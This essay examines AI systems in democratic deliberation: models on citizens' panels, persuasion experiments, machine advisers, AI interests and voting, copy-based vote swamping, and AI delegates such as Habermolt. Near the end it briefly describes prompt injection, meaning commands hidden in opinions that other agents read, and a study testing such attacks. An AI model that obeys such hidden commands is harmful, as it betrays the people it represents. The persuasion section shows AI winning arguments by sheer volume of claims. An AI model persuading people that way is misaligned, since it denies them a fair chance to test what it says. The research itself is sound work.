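A sponsor, such as a union or a care company, might enter the model to argue its case. The sponsor can stand by the opinions as well as the facts, and it will lose credibility if they turn out to be wrong. But the model is then the sponsor's spokesman, a use that Butlin and Viebahn allow for when they accept that people can make assertions through an AI system. A spokesman has no standing apart from that of the person or body he represents. If a union already has a member on the panel, putting a model beside her should not give it a second turn to speak. (Speaking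 for an absent individual raises further problems of consent and accuracy.)

A language model does not give the panel another accountable member. If the model has a sponsor, it adds a voice for someone who already has one, and if it has no sponsor, nobody is accountable for its position.

Monti would divide the responsibility among owners, developers, users and people who share the text, case by case, according to who was decisive in bringing it into the discussion. He also requires the people involved to disclose that an AI system wrote the text and who introduced it, and to be ready to respond to challenges. Dividing responsibility makes sense in an inquiry held afterwards, but a panellist who doubts a figure during a session needs one person to ask. Organisers could name that person beforehand and strike out any claim he or she will not defend.

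### Living under the decision

The model will never need care, pay council tax or lose a house. Monti thinks this matters in formal democratic procedures, whose legitimacy depends on citizens jointly authoring the law. The people who speak should therefore correspond closely to the people the outcome affects. Unlike the model, a panellist who recommends a higher tax will have to pay it.

Citizens' assemblies regularly listen to outsiders. An expert on care funding who lives in Leeds can address a panel in Camden, and her distance from the dispute may make her evidence more useful. She leaves before the residents deliberate and vote. Having to live under the decision is therefore a requirement only for members, so a language model that does not meet it may still provide evidence.

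Some rules are about AI systems themselves. For example, Camden might forbid the use of any program to assess how much care a person needs. Such a rule would restrict what a model does, but the council and its suppliers would have to comply with it and face any penalty.

### Arguing as an equal

Habermas held that equals in discussion must be able to exchange roles. He applied this idea to genetic engineering and worried that someone whose capacities another person had designed could never be the designer's equal. He observed that society had so far consisted of "persons born, not persons made". Monti extends the worry to language models, whose developers set the guidelines they follow. Parents also shape their children's opinions, but the children can dispute those opinions when they grow up.

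In persuasion, the inequality runs the other way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system arguing for the proposal, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. They measured each group's effect against that of a chat about a neutral subject.

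| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI systems in the same experiment, while the other rows use an average across experiments. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours each on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them and to see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved slightly, but by too little to rule out chance.

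In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI system, talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, or chatted about something neutral. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral group, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

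Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems averaged 294 words a reply and responded in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

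These were one-to-one text conversations between strangers, and nobody argued the other side. In an assembly another resident could object, which might reduce the effect a good deal. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. But a panel usually votes at the end of its sessions, before much of this fading can happen.

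Arguing better than other participants does not wrong them. If a lottery picks a barrister and a shy pensioner for a panel, she will probably win more arguments than he does, but he has no complaint as long as he has a fair chance to speak and reply. Equality in deliberation means a fair opportunity to influence the others, which people can have without being equally persuasive. If the barrister changes the pensioner's mind by giving him a better reason, he has gained something.

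The AI's advantage is harder to defend because it depended so much on how many claims it made. It made 37 in 14 minutes, which left under 25 seconds to read, consider and answer each one. Speaking at that pace denies the other participants a fair chance to test the claims, even if all of them are true. That does seem wrong, though the people who put the model on the panel are at fault, not the model.

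Organisers could limit the length and speed of the model's messages, much as they limit people's speaking time. Even with those limits, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions about twice as far as ordinary members of the public did. The model would therefore be the equal of a debating champion. A champion chosen by lottery would have a right to argue as persuasively as they could. The model has no such right, so the organisers could restrict it further or remove it, and would owe an explanation only to the residents who found it useful.

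Giving every side its own model would not remove the inequality either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They also suggest that cheap, persuasive AI might help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer opponents.

Monti is concerned that models could also influence people more slowly, by changing the words they use to say what they value. If models always called a home an "asset", residents might gradually stop describing it as the place where they raised their children. He regards this as a risk of domination, because companies and governments can influence a model's vocabulary without answering to the people who adopt it. His argument is theoretical, and he does not measure whether anyone's vocabulary has changed. A panel can reduce the risk by asking residents to describe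 the problem in their own words before they hear from a model.

### Advisers without a seat

A language model can be useful to a deliberating body without being a partner in its deliberation. Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, proposes that language models could replace human experts as advisers to elected assemblies. He imagines several hundred representatives who have to draft a complicated regulation. They consult the models, then deliberate and vote without them.

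Experts are scarce and expensive, and an assembly usually hears them all together at a fixed time. A model can answer each representative separately, whenever she likes. She can ask it to explain a point more simply, focus on the question she has to decide, or connect the economics of a proposal with the law. Špecián also expects private consultation to help representatives form their own judgements before the debate, which makes groupthink less likely. These benefits depend on representatives using the model, and hardly anyone in Camden used KnowMore, which offered panellists a simple version of this service.

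Models sometimes invent facts, but Špecián expects this to become less common. He worries more that the developer's values will shape the advice, and so enter the assembly's decision without anyone having voted for them.

He relies first on protections that assemblies already have. In a debate, representatives must give reasons for their claims, which exposes bad advice and hidden assumptions. Voting then tends to cancel out random mistakes. If 301 representatives judge a question independently, each with a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 96 per cent of the time. But if they all follow one model with the same 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right only 55 per cent of the time. Voting protects against mistakes only if they are independent, and a single popular adviser would make them less independent.

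Špecián's additional safeguards partly address this. Representatives could consult several models trained on different data and compare the answers, though this would help less if the models had learned the same errors from similar texts. The assembly, not the developer, could set the rules for training its advisers. Representatives could learn how to question them, using materials the public can also read. Each recommendation could come with a dissenting opinion that sets out the recommendation's weaknesses and the value judgements behind it. Špecián adapts this last idea from the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who proposed it for human experts.

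People rarely noticed false claims in the persuasion experiments, which gives some reason to doubt that debate will expose a model's mistakes. Representatives may do better, because their opponents have a motive to look for errors. Špecián also describes models as free of the personal ambitions and conflicts of interest that affect human experts. That may be true, but the companies that supply the models have interests too. He gives AI regulation as an example of a problem that needs several kinds of expertise, and an assembly would be unwise to take advice on it only from the AI industry's own products. He leaves combinations of human and machine advisers out of his comparison to keep it simple, but a real assembly could use both. He has not tested the proposal, but he suggests experiments that would compare human and machine advisers in simulated assemblies.

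Another advantage of his arrangement is that representatives remain responsible for their decisions. If one of them wrongly tells the chamber that a cap on care costs would protect every homeowner, she cannot excuse herself by blaming the model, and voters can remove her. Nobody can vote out a panel chosen by lot, so a council that gave such a panel a machine adviser would also need to appoint an official to check the adviser's facts and correct them in front of the residents.

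## Would an AI system with interests of its own have a claim to take part?

Several objections to giving a language model a seat on Camden's panel rested on its having nothing to lose. A later system might be able to suffer, or have plans that matter to it, and so have something to lose. A simple argument is that anyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to a say in it, so such a system would have a claim whenever a decision affected its interests.

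The argument that having interests gives an AI system a claim to a say does not require the system to speak sincerely or answer for its words, as a partner in deliberation must. Babies can't do these things either, and their interests still count. But "a say" can mean a vote, a hearing, or only having one's interests taken into account, and the argument is much stronger for taking the system's interests into account than for giving it a vote.

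### Who belongs to the people that decides

A democracy has to decide who may take part before it can vote on anything. It can't decide this by voting, because someone would first have to decide who votes on it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. For example, a care worker who lives in Barnet but looks after people in Camden has a stake in Camden's care policy. If Camden's residents voted on whether to consult her, she would already be excluded from that vote.

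The all-affected principle would give an AI system with interests of its own a claim to take part, because it gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Warren's *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017) traces the principle's appeal to a basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), reads the principle as covering everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean nearly everyone in the world. For example, if a council votes to keep every care home open, the residents of a home it might have closed still had a stake in the vote.

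The all-subjected principle gives a say only to those whom the law binds. If Britain taxes imported flowers and a grower in Kenya loses sales, he has a claim under the all-affected principle but not under this one, because the tax law does not require him to do anything.

The two principles also disagree about AI. Suppose Parliament orders developers to delete any model that has helped someone break into a hospital's computers, and to retrain all similar models. If these models have an interest in continuing as they are, the law affects them about as severely as a law can affect anyone, so the all-affected principle gives them a strong claim to take part. The all-subjected principle would give them none, because the legal duty falls on the developers, just as it falls on the owner when a court orders a dangerous dog to be put down.

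A legislature could make AI systems legal persons, which can have rights and duties of their own. They would then qualify for a say under the simplest version of the all-subjected principle, however crude they were. They would lose that say if the legislature withdrew the status. This version of the principle is therefore a poor test of who deserves a say, because it lets the people in power choose whom they answer to.

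A more demanding version requires that the law can have legitimate authority over the system. This is possible only if the system can follow a rule because it is the law, as a driver does when stopping at a red light on an empty road. A model that avoids illegal outputs because its training penalised them may be more like a driver who stops at a barrier. Nobody has shown that a model can do more than this, though it would be rash to rule it out for future systems.

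The all-affected principle seems better for deciding whose interests a legislature should weigh, while the demanding version of the all-subjected principle seems better for deciding who should vote. For example, a dog about to be put down deserves consideration, but no one thinks it should have been able to vote for the government.

### What would count as an interest

A chess program has a goal, and so in a sense does a virus. If having a goal were enough, both would have a claim under the all-affected principle. The principle's defenders therefore need a narrower idea of an interest, such as a creature's interest in avoiding pain. Some philosophers also require the ability to form and pursue a plan of life, but that would exclude small children, whose interests plainly matter. It makes more sense to say that any being that can feel is owed consideration, and that a vote also requires the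 ability to judge public questions. In human adults these abilities nearly always go together, but an AI system might be able to feel without being able to judge public questions, or the reverse.

Whether any present system has interests in this sense is very uncertain. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, yet Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain". Its researchers have found structures inside the model that resemble emotions and drive its behaviour, but they caution that this does not show whether the model feels anything. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

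*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) considers consciousness unlikely in current neural networks because of their architecture. It adds that even a conscious model would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because such systems run as swarms. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) is more open to the possibility, since it holds that a computer running the right processes could be conscious. It also points out that a fairly simple learning program, given a virtual body with damage sensors, could pass most of the behavioural tests used for pain in animals. This may mean that such programs can suffer, or that the tests are not good enough for machines, and behaviour alone can't show which.

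Even if a model had interests, it would be hard to say what harmed them. A developer that deletes a running model may still have a stored copy it can restart, in which case deletion is more like sleep than death. Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping such copies of early systems so that people can compensate them later. Altering a model's wishes is a stranger case. An earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020), describes a hypothetical digital mind whose only wish is that someone press a red button at least once. A government could satisfy a discontented model by rewriting its wishes instead of changing the law, which would be a monstrous way to treat a citizen.

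### A million and one copies

Suppose, though, that a model does have interests and good judgement, and that a country with 1,000,000 human voters gives each such system a vote. If an operator starts 1,000,001 copies of the model, the copies hold a majority and can outvote all the humans combined.

The operator would rarely need a million and one copies. If the humans split 520,000 to 480,000, then 40,001 copies voting with the smaller side would reverse the result. At an invented price of 10p to run each copy long enough to vote, those copies would cost about £4,000, and the full million and one about £100,000. The operator could switch them off after the vote.

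Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to multiply until they run short of hardware, so their population might grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Under ordinary democratic principles, the new majority would then control taxes, benefits and property. Parents can't choose how their children will vote, but makers of digital minds might be able to choose how those minds vote. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

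An operator who sets a model's preferences also decides how its copies will vote, so the election counts the operator's opinion once for each copy. This would be true even if the designer meant well. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of contented digital minds designed to want to protect humans. That might keep people safe, but the elections would add nothing to what the designers had already decided. Shulman and Bostrom also raise the worry that it would be wrong to shape human children's inclinations in such detail.

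### Other ways to count

One remedy is to give one vote to each lineage, meaning all the copies descended from one original. The operator's 1,000,001 copies would then share one vote, and the humans would keep their million votes. Shulman and Bostrom similarly propose that the creator of duplicates might have to share his or her own vote with them. Under that rule, copies made by a company would have no vote, because the company has none to share.

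They defend the idea by applying it to people. If people could duplicate themselves at will, they would surely change the constitution so that whoever could afford the most clones did not win elections. Because people would accept such a rule for themselves, applying it to machines does not discriminate against them for being machines.

Giving each lineage one vote is still unfair to copies that go on to lead separate lives. Identical twins get a vote each, whatever their parents' motives for having them. Lineages are also hard to define. If every model trained from the same original belongs to one lineage, very different minds have to share a vote. If each retrained version starts a new lineage, the operator can give a million copies different hobbies and manners of speech, leave their politics unchanged, and claim a million votes. Officials would have to judge which differences between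 minds are politically important, and that power would be very easy to abuse.

A cap on the combined weight of AI votes avoids these judgements. With a limit of 5 per cent of the total, the copies would have the weight of 52,632 votes, however many of them there were. They could no longer outvote a united public, but they could still decide any election in which the two human sides were less than 5.3 percentage points apart. Identical copies would probably all vote the same way, which a human minority of that size seldom does. A limit of 0.1 per cent would reduce their weight to 1,001 votes. That is safer for the humans, but it is close to an insult if the copies really are a million separate beings, because each would have about a thousandth of a human's vote.

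Votes could also be weighted by how much a decision affects each voter, an idea Angell and Huseby discuss in *The All Affected Principle*. AI systems would then have little weight in decisions about care charges but a great deal in decisions about whether to delete AI systems. They would have the most power over the laws meant to control them. Angell and Huseby also consider a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca to give everyone an equal stock of voting power to divide among decisions as they like, but a million copies of an AI system would receive a million such stocks.

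The alternative is to control the copying of AI systems. Shulman and Bostrom mention permits, quotas, and a bond that creators would pay in advance to cover the needs of the minds they make. These rules would keep votes equal, but enforcing them would require inspectors with access to private computers. A government would also have to decide how to treat illegal copies. Shulman and Bostrom would let a government limit those copies' political power, because otherwise people could benefit from breaking the rules.

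### A guardian instead of a vote

Each of these schemes rests on the assumption that a being with interests should have some share of the vote. But a six-year-old in Camden has no vote, despite her large interest in who looks after her grandmother, and few people think the council wrongs her by not giving her one, though it would wrong her if it ignored her. Bostrom and Shulman make the same point about digital minds when they argue that two beings can have the same moral status without a right to the same treatment.

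A guardian or an ombudsman could meet the weaker claim. Before Parliament ordered the deletion of a model, this official would report on what deletion would do to it, and Parliament would have to publish a reply. An operator would gain nothing by copying the model, because one official can speak for any number of copies. The official might report that a million beings will suffer, and legislators should take that number seriously, but only the legislators would vote.

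As precedents, Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations, and the United Kingdom has a committee that advises ministers on the sentience of animals. In one way, an AI system would have a stronger case than future generations, because a model facing deletion under a new law already exists and can be affected by the decision. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that present decisions can't affect people who live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle does not require anyone to include them.

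But a guardian's work would be harder than a parent's. People know roughly what children need because they were children themselves, but what is good for an AI system may be quite different. The guardian can't rely on asking the model either, because its developer has trained it how to answer. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a developer could engineer a model's consent. They want something like child protection services for digital minds, because a cruel owner could create and mistreat them unseen inside a private computer. A guardian paid by the developer would be worthless. Even an independent guardian would lack a check that parents have, because children grow up and can tell their parents they were wrong.

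A system that could argue for itself might also have a right to be heard directly, without having a vote. Officials who read submissions for their arguments would have no reason to give a million identical letters more weight than one. They would still have to limit the length and number of submissions, because sheer volume makes AI systems much more persuasive. The right would be easy to grant, and easy to withdraw if evidence later showed that the system had no interests, whereas any votes it had cast would already have helped to choose a government. That is a good reason to start with a guardian and a hearing when a being's interests are in doubt.

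### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have decided the legal question in advance, with little partisan dispute. The Regulatory Review, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) and the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy record the following measures.

| State | Status | What it excludes or would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Law since 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively | Legal personhood for AI |
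| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in state law |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate | Legal personhood for AI |
| Ohio | Pending in June 2026 | Legal personhood; the bill also declares AI nonsentient |
| Missouri | Several bills, listed as pending in June 2026 | Personhood, marriage, property and running a company |
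| South Carolina, Washington | Listed as pending in June 2026 | Personhood for AI, and for things such as weather and astronomical objects |

The June list, from The Regulatory Review, calls for some caution because it still counted Tennessee's bill as pending two months after the bill became law. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Democratic representative in Kentucky has requested a similar bill for 2027.

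Most sponsors are worried about blame. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that the maker of a self-driving car must not be able to shift blame for a crash onto its software. Tennessee's sponsors were also concerned about elections. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for public office. The opposition has been mostly commercial. At a hearing covered in KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026), the state's chamber of commerce objected that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and deter investment.

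These laws matter most under the simple version of the all-subjected principle, since a system that can't be a legal person can't have legal duties and so can't qualify. They make no difference under the all-affected principle, because denying a model the right to own a house, for example, doesn't change whether it suffers.

Tennessee's law, as enacted, defines only who counts as a person in the state's statutes. A legislature can decide that question, and the definition is enough to keep liability with companies. The Ohio bill and one Missouri bill, *HB 1769*, also declare that AI has no consciousness or self-awareness, which adds nothing to a company's liability and may turn out to be false. Animals are not legal persons in most places either, but laws against cruelty still protect them. A statute that declares every AI system nonsentient would make it awkward to pass such a law for machines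 or to appoint a guardian for them.

In his Regulatory Review article, Tony Rost complains that none of these measures has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. He suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies require legislators to reconsider them. Either change would leave companies fully liable in the meantime.

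## Can an AI agent speak for a person who is absent?

Eleven residents missed the last phase of Camden's care panel. They had opinions and could have given them if they had attended, so they did not need a guardian. An AI delegate might have spoken for each of them. Researchers usually build delegates as AI agents, which are language models that can carry out a series of tasks without someone directing every step.

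Theorists of political representation have long asked what entitles someone to speak for people who are absent. One condition is authorisation, which means that the people represented gave the representative the job, as voters do at an election. She should also be faithful, so that what she says and does fits their views or interests, and accountable, so that they can find out what she did, demand an explanation and replace her. A councillor who wins fairly and then breaks every promise is authorised but not faithful, while a journalist who reports tenants' views perfectly is faithful even though the tenants never appointed him and can't dismiss him.

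Theorists also distinguish representatives who follow instructions from those who use their own judgement about what is best for people. Few people would want a language model to judge what is best for them, so an AI delegate should follow instructions. But a panellist who gave an interview in the autumn has left no instructions about a proposal made in the spring. Her delegate has to infer what she would say, and this inference causes most of the difficulties with delegates.

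### Groups that appointed nobody

Some proposals do not require authorisation. Croce (2025), in *Chatbot Democracy*, considers whether chatbots might act as "posthuman representatives" in deliberation, for example by taking a seat for a marginalised group or an ecosystem. *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, argues that AI can give a voice to people nobody has heard from, provided its makers and users take care.

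In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested an AI tool with a 19-person student assembly on how to make a campus more sustainable. The tool transcribed the conversation live and generated comments from the perspectives of absent stakeholders. Students and facilitators said it started new discussions and raised points they had not considered, but they also found some of the comments too general and worried that groups would come to rely on AI to imagine other people's perspectives.

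The comments were probably general because the cleaners on a campus disagree with one another, and a model that speaks for "the cleaners" must either pick one of their views or say something vague enough to cover them all. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) adds that language models struggle to represent the opinions of minority groups, who are often the people absent from the discussion.

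An assembly can ask real cleaners for their views. If it consults a simulated cleaner instead, it may believe that it has heard from them, which could leave them worse off than if their absence were obvious. Nobody can ask a river for its views, and a human advocate has no authorisation from it either, so the lack of authorisation is no special objection to using a model. But a river has no opinions for a model to reproduce. The model can only make claims about what is good for the river, which an ecologist could also make and would have to defend. A simulated cleaner or river can usefully remind an assembly of what it has overlooked, but neither should have a vote.

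A political party is an easier case, since it has members, records and a way of appointing people to speak for it. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, builds "digital twins" of Swiss parties. A digital twin is a model that uses data about someone to reproduce what they would say or choose. Researchers can check one person's twin against her own answers, but he points out that a party's twin has to preserve the disagreements among its members. He therefore builds an agent for each lawmaker from their parliamentary record, then has each party's agents deliberate to see whether their statements cover more of the party's internal views than its official communications do.

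### How Habermolt works

The best evidence on AI delegates for individuals comes from a public website. *Habermolt* describes how five researchers, one of whom also worked on the Habermas Machine, built the site and what happened when people used it.

A user starts by chatting with her agent. The researchers instruct the model to limit its messages to three sentences, ask one question at a time, and respond to what she has said. When she says something important about her values, the model adds it to a memory, a plain text document the agent uses in every later discussion.

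She then sets how often the agent should look for discussions to join. Each time it runs, the model goes through the open discussions and joins one if the memory seems to contain enough to represent her. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences without consulting her, and she may not know that the discussion exists. Under its instructions, the model must make a clear claim in the first sentence and give her strongest reason in the second. It must avoid "however" and other hedges, and say so if the memory gives no clear signal. She can also send the agent to a particular discussion, and it will interview her about the topic first.

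The agents can read every opinion in a discussion. An agent may propose a statement for the whole group if an important position seems to be missing, and each agent ranks all the proposed statements. The software then picks the winner using the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses. Discussions have no rounds or fixed end. When an agent adds a statement, the software places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents next run, and recalculates the winner.

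The user can change the agent's memory of her, and her opinions, rankings and statements, whenever she likes. Once a week she receives an email about one of her agent's recent actions. A language model compares these actions with the memory and picks the one most likely to misrepresent her. This check can't catch a mistake in the memory itself, because an opinion that repeats the mistake will match the memory.

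In principle, Habermolt therefore meets all three conditions. The user authorises the agent, the interview is meant to make it faithful, and her right to edit makes it accountable.

### What the delegates wrote

When the researchers reported their results, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, and its 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions. The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were to one another, because they did not have the users' own opinions to compare with the agents'. On their measure, two texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts score much lower.

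| How the agent produced the opinion | Opinions | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 766 | 0.745 |
| From an agent that the user ran outside the site | 107 | 0.747 |
| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory in one discussion began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all these agents had what the researchers call a substantial memory of their user, but the threshold for "substantial" was 200 characters, or about two sentences. Opinions based on longer memories were, if anything, slightly more alike (a correlation of 0.15).

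A plausible explanation is that when the memory contains little about a topic, the model gives the answer it would give for anyone. The agents that users ran outside the site presumably used a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as similar, so the cause is probably not peculiar to one model.

These figures are suggestive at best. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the people who completed one may already have had stronger or more unusual views. Similarity between opinions is also a poor measure of how faithfully an agent represents its user. If the users agreed with each other, similar opinions would be accurate, and an agent that invented an eccentric opinion for each user would score very well. A better test would ask users to write their own opinion before seeing the agent's, and then compare the two.

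The researchers also compared the group statements from Habermolt's procedure with those from nine others on ten discussions. Two language models judged whether each agent's user would prefer a statement to one that a single model had written directly from all the opinions. They also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

| Procedure | Preferred (GPT judge) | Preferred (Claude judge) | Actionable (GPT judge) | Actionable (Claude judge) |
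|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The researchers conclude that representativeness trades off against actionability, because a statement that names who must do what, and by when, will lose some supporters. That makes sense, but the estimated loss of support depends on which AI model is the judge, and neither estimate came from asking users. Specific wording loses most of the support according to the GPT judge, but hardly any according to the Claude judge, which also rates the specific statement as almost twice as actionable.

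### Few people check

Of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. It seems more likely that most of the other 83 never looked at what their agents had submitted than that they were satisfied with it. Nobody but the user has a reason to check what her agent said, whereas opponents and local reporters will publicise an elected councillor's mistakes.

The few corrections that users explained show what they wanted changed, although about half followed an email about actions the researchers had picked out as risky. Some users toned down a claim, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The ban on hedging may have caused some of these overstatements, since it stops the agent from expressing a user's qualified agreement. Others added a consideration the agent had left out. One user complained, "I don't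 even know what this is saying." Another objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The model revised the argument to accept this point but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up.

A correction usually updates the agent's memory, so its later opinions improve. But the site does not correct opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere. The user has to find and change each one herself, which is more work if the agent has joined many discussions. The software also can't distinguish a user who says "my agent got this wrong" from one who has changed her mind.

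### A test of faithful representation

*Habermolt* measured faithfulness indirectly, but other researchers have proposed a definition. According to Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, a delegate is faithful if the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one it would have reached had the person taken part herself. In simplified form, they measure

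gap = expected payoff if she takes part − expected payoff if her delegate does

where the payoff is a score for how good the final outcome is for her. They take the largest gap, in either direction, across the decision procedures the delegate might face. A gap of zero is perfect.

They don't require the delegate to copy the panellist's words. That would be too strict, because an angry panellist and a polite delegate who make the same point may have the same effect on the result. It would also be too lax, because a small difference in wording can change the course of the discussion, and these differences add up over several exchanges.

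To test the idea, they used records of 1,662 discussions that British participants had held with the Habermas Machine. They trained models to write each participant's criticism of the first draft, given the participant's written opinion. In a discussion of a wealth tax, one man accepted the tax but warned that rich people would leave if it were too severe. The larger of the two trained models wrote much the same thing, while the smaller one merely agreed with the draft. Predicted approval of the final statement fell little or not at all when criticisms from trained models replaced the participants' own, but it fell significantly when the criticisms came from untrained models.

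The participants had written their own opinions, so the models did only part of the job. Another model estimated the approval, and Jarrett and colleagues say people would have to confirm it. They intend such delegates to simulate how a procedure would work, not to replace people who have to answer for a decision.

Their definition has a weakness. If 25 of 30 panellists support a proposal, an absent panellist's delegate could vote the wrong way without affecting the outcome. Something similar happened in the experiment when the researchers replaced only one person's criticism. The final statements were about equally close to the original whichever model wrote the replacement, probably because the mediator tends to disregard unusual criticisms. Requiring a match under several procedures makes the test harder to pass by luck. But an official who miscounts a ballot wrongs the voter even if that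 ballot would not have decided the election, so a delegate should also have to give the opinion or ranking that the absent person would have given.

### Predicting a person's choices

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether models can predict individual choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose online between pairs of policies drawn from 67 that the two main candidates had proposed. The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers and tested them on the other half. The best model was right 77 per cent of the time and the next three about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models generally did better than a rule that assumed people always prefer their own side's policies.

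That accuracy is respectable for a poll but poor for a delegate, because a delegate that is right three times in four has only about a 6 per cent chance of getting ten independent choices all correct. The models in this test also based their predictions only on characteristics such as a volunteer's age, education, location and political orientation. Two 26-year-old liberal men with master's degrees in Rio de Janeiro would get the same predictions, so the models were predicting the choices of a type of person rather than an individual. Adding someone's earlier choices should help, and it did improve the estimates of what the whole group wanted.

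The models were useful for estimating what the whole group thought, even without those choices. The preferences of a random 5 per cent of the volunteers explained about 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the policies were with everyone. Adding the models' predictions raised this to about 75 per cent. An organiser can therefore use predictions to learn what a population thinks even if they are too inaccurate to cast any one person's vote.

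### Unequal delegates

All six models predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than those of people without a degree. Such differences can change the result of a vote. Suppose that 480 of 1,000 residents support a tax rise and 520 oppose it. If AI delegates correctly represent 80 per cent of the supporters but only 65 per cent of the opponents, the tax rise will get 384 votes from supporters' delegates and 182 mistaken votes from opponents' delegates, and will pass by 566 to 434. Some of the models' answers also depended on which option came first. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for real use.

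Accurate delegates may still have unequal influence. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people and divided a budget between four priorities. An agent moved the final budget closer to its person's wishes if its instructions told it to write more, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or used Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the four other models tested. If everyone brought their own delegate, people who could write better instructions or pay for a better model would have an advantage. An organiser could give everyone the same model and limit the length of its messages.

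People might also attack each other's delegates. Agents on Habermolt read what other agents have written, so someone could try prompt injection, which means hiding a command in an opinion in the hope that other agents will obey it. Gudiño-Rosero tested such attacks on the drafting of group statements, using opinions from a 2023 British experiment, and found that their success depended on the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric.

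### Why prediction is not participation

Even a delegate that had an exact record of a panellist's opinions in the autumn might misrepresent her in the spring, because people change their minds while they deliberate. If she had come back to the Camden panel, a tenant's story might have persuaded her to support a higher tax. A delegate that followed her autumn opinion would vote against the tax. A better delegate might predict that the story would persuade her and vote for it, but she does not yet hold that view and has never heard the story. She might also have changed the tenant's mind by describing an experience that she never mentioned in her interview.

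Anthis and colleagues found some evidence that people are more satisfied when they take part in a discussion than when an AI agent speaks for them. They had 746 Americans try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. Each participant joined a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent speak for them in such a discussion, and gave their opinions to a single AI system that wrote the policy by itself. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part, 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single system. Participants rated the first two about equally fair.

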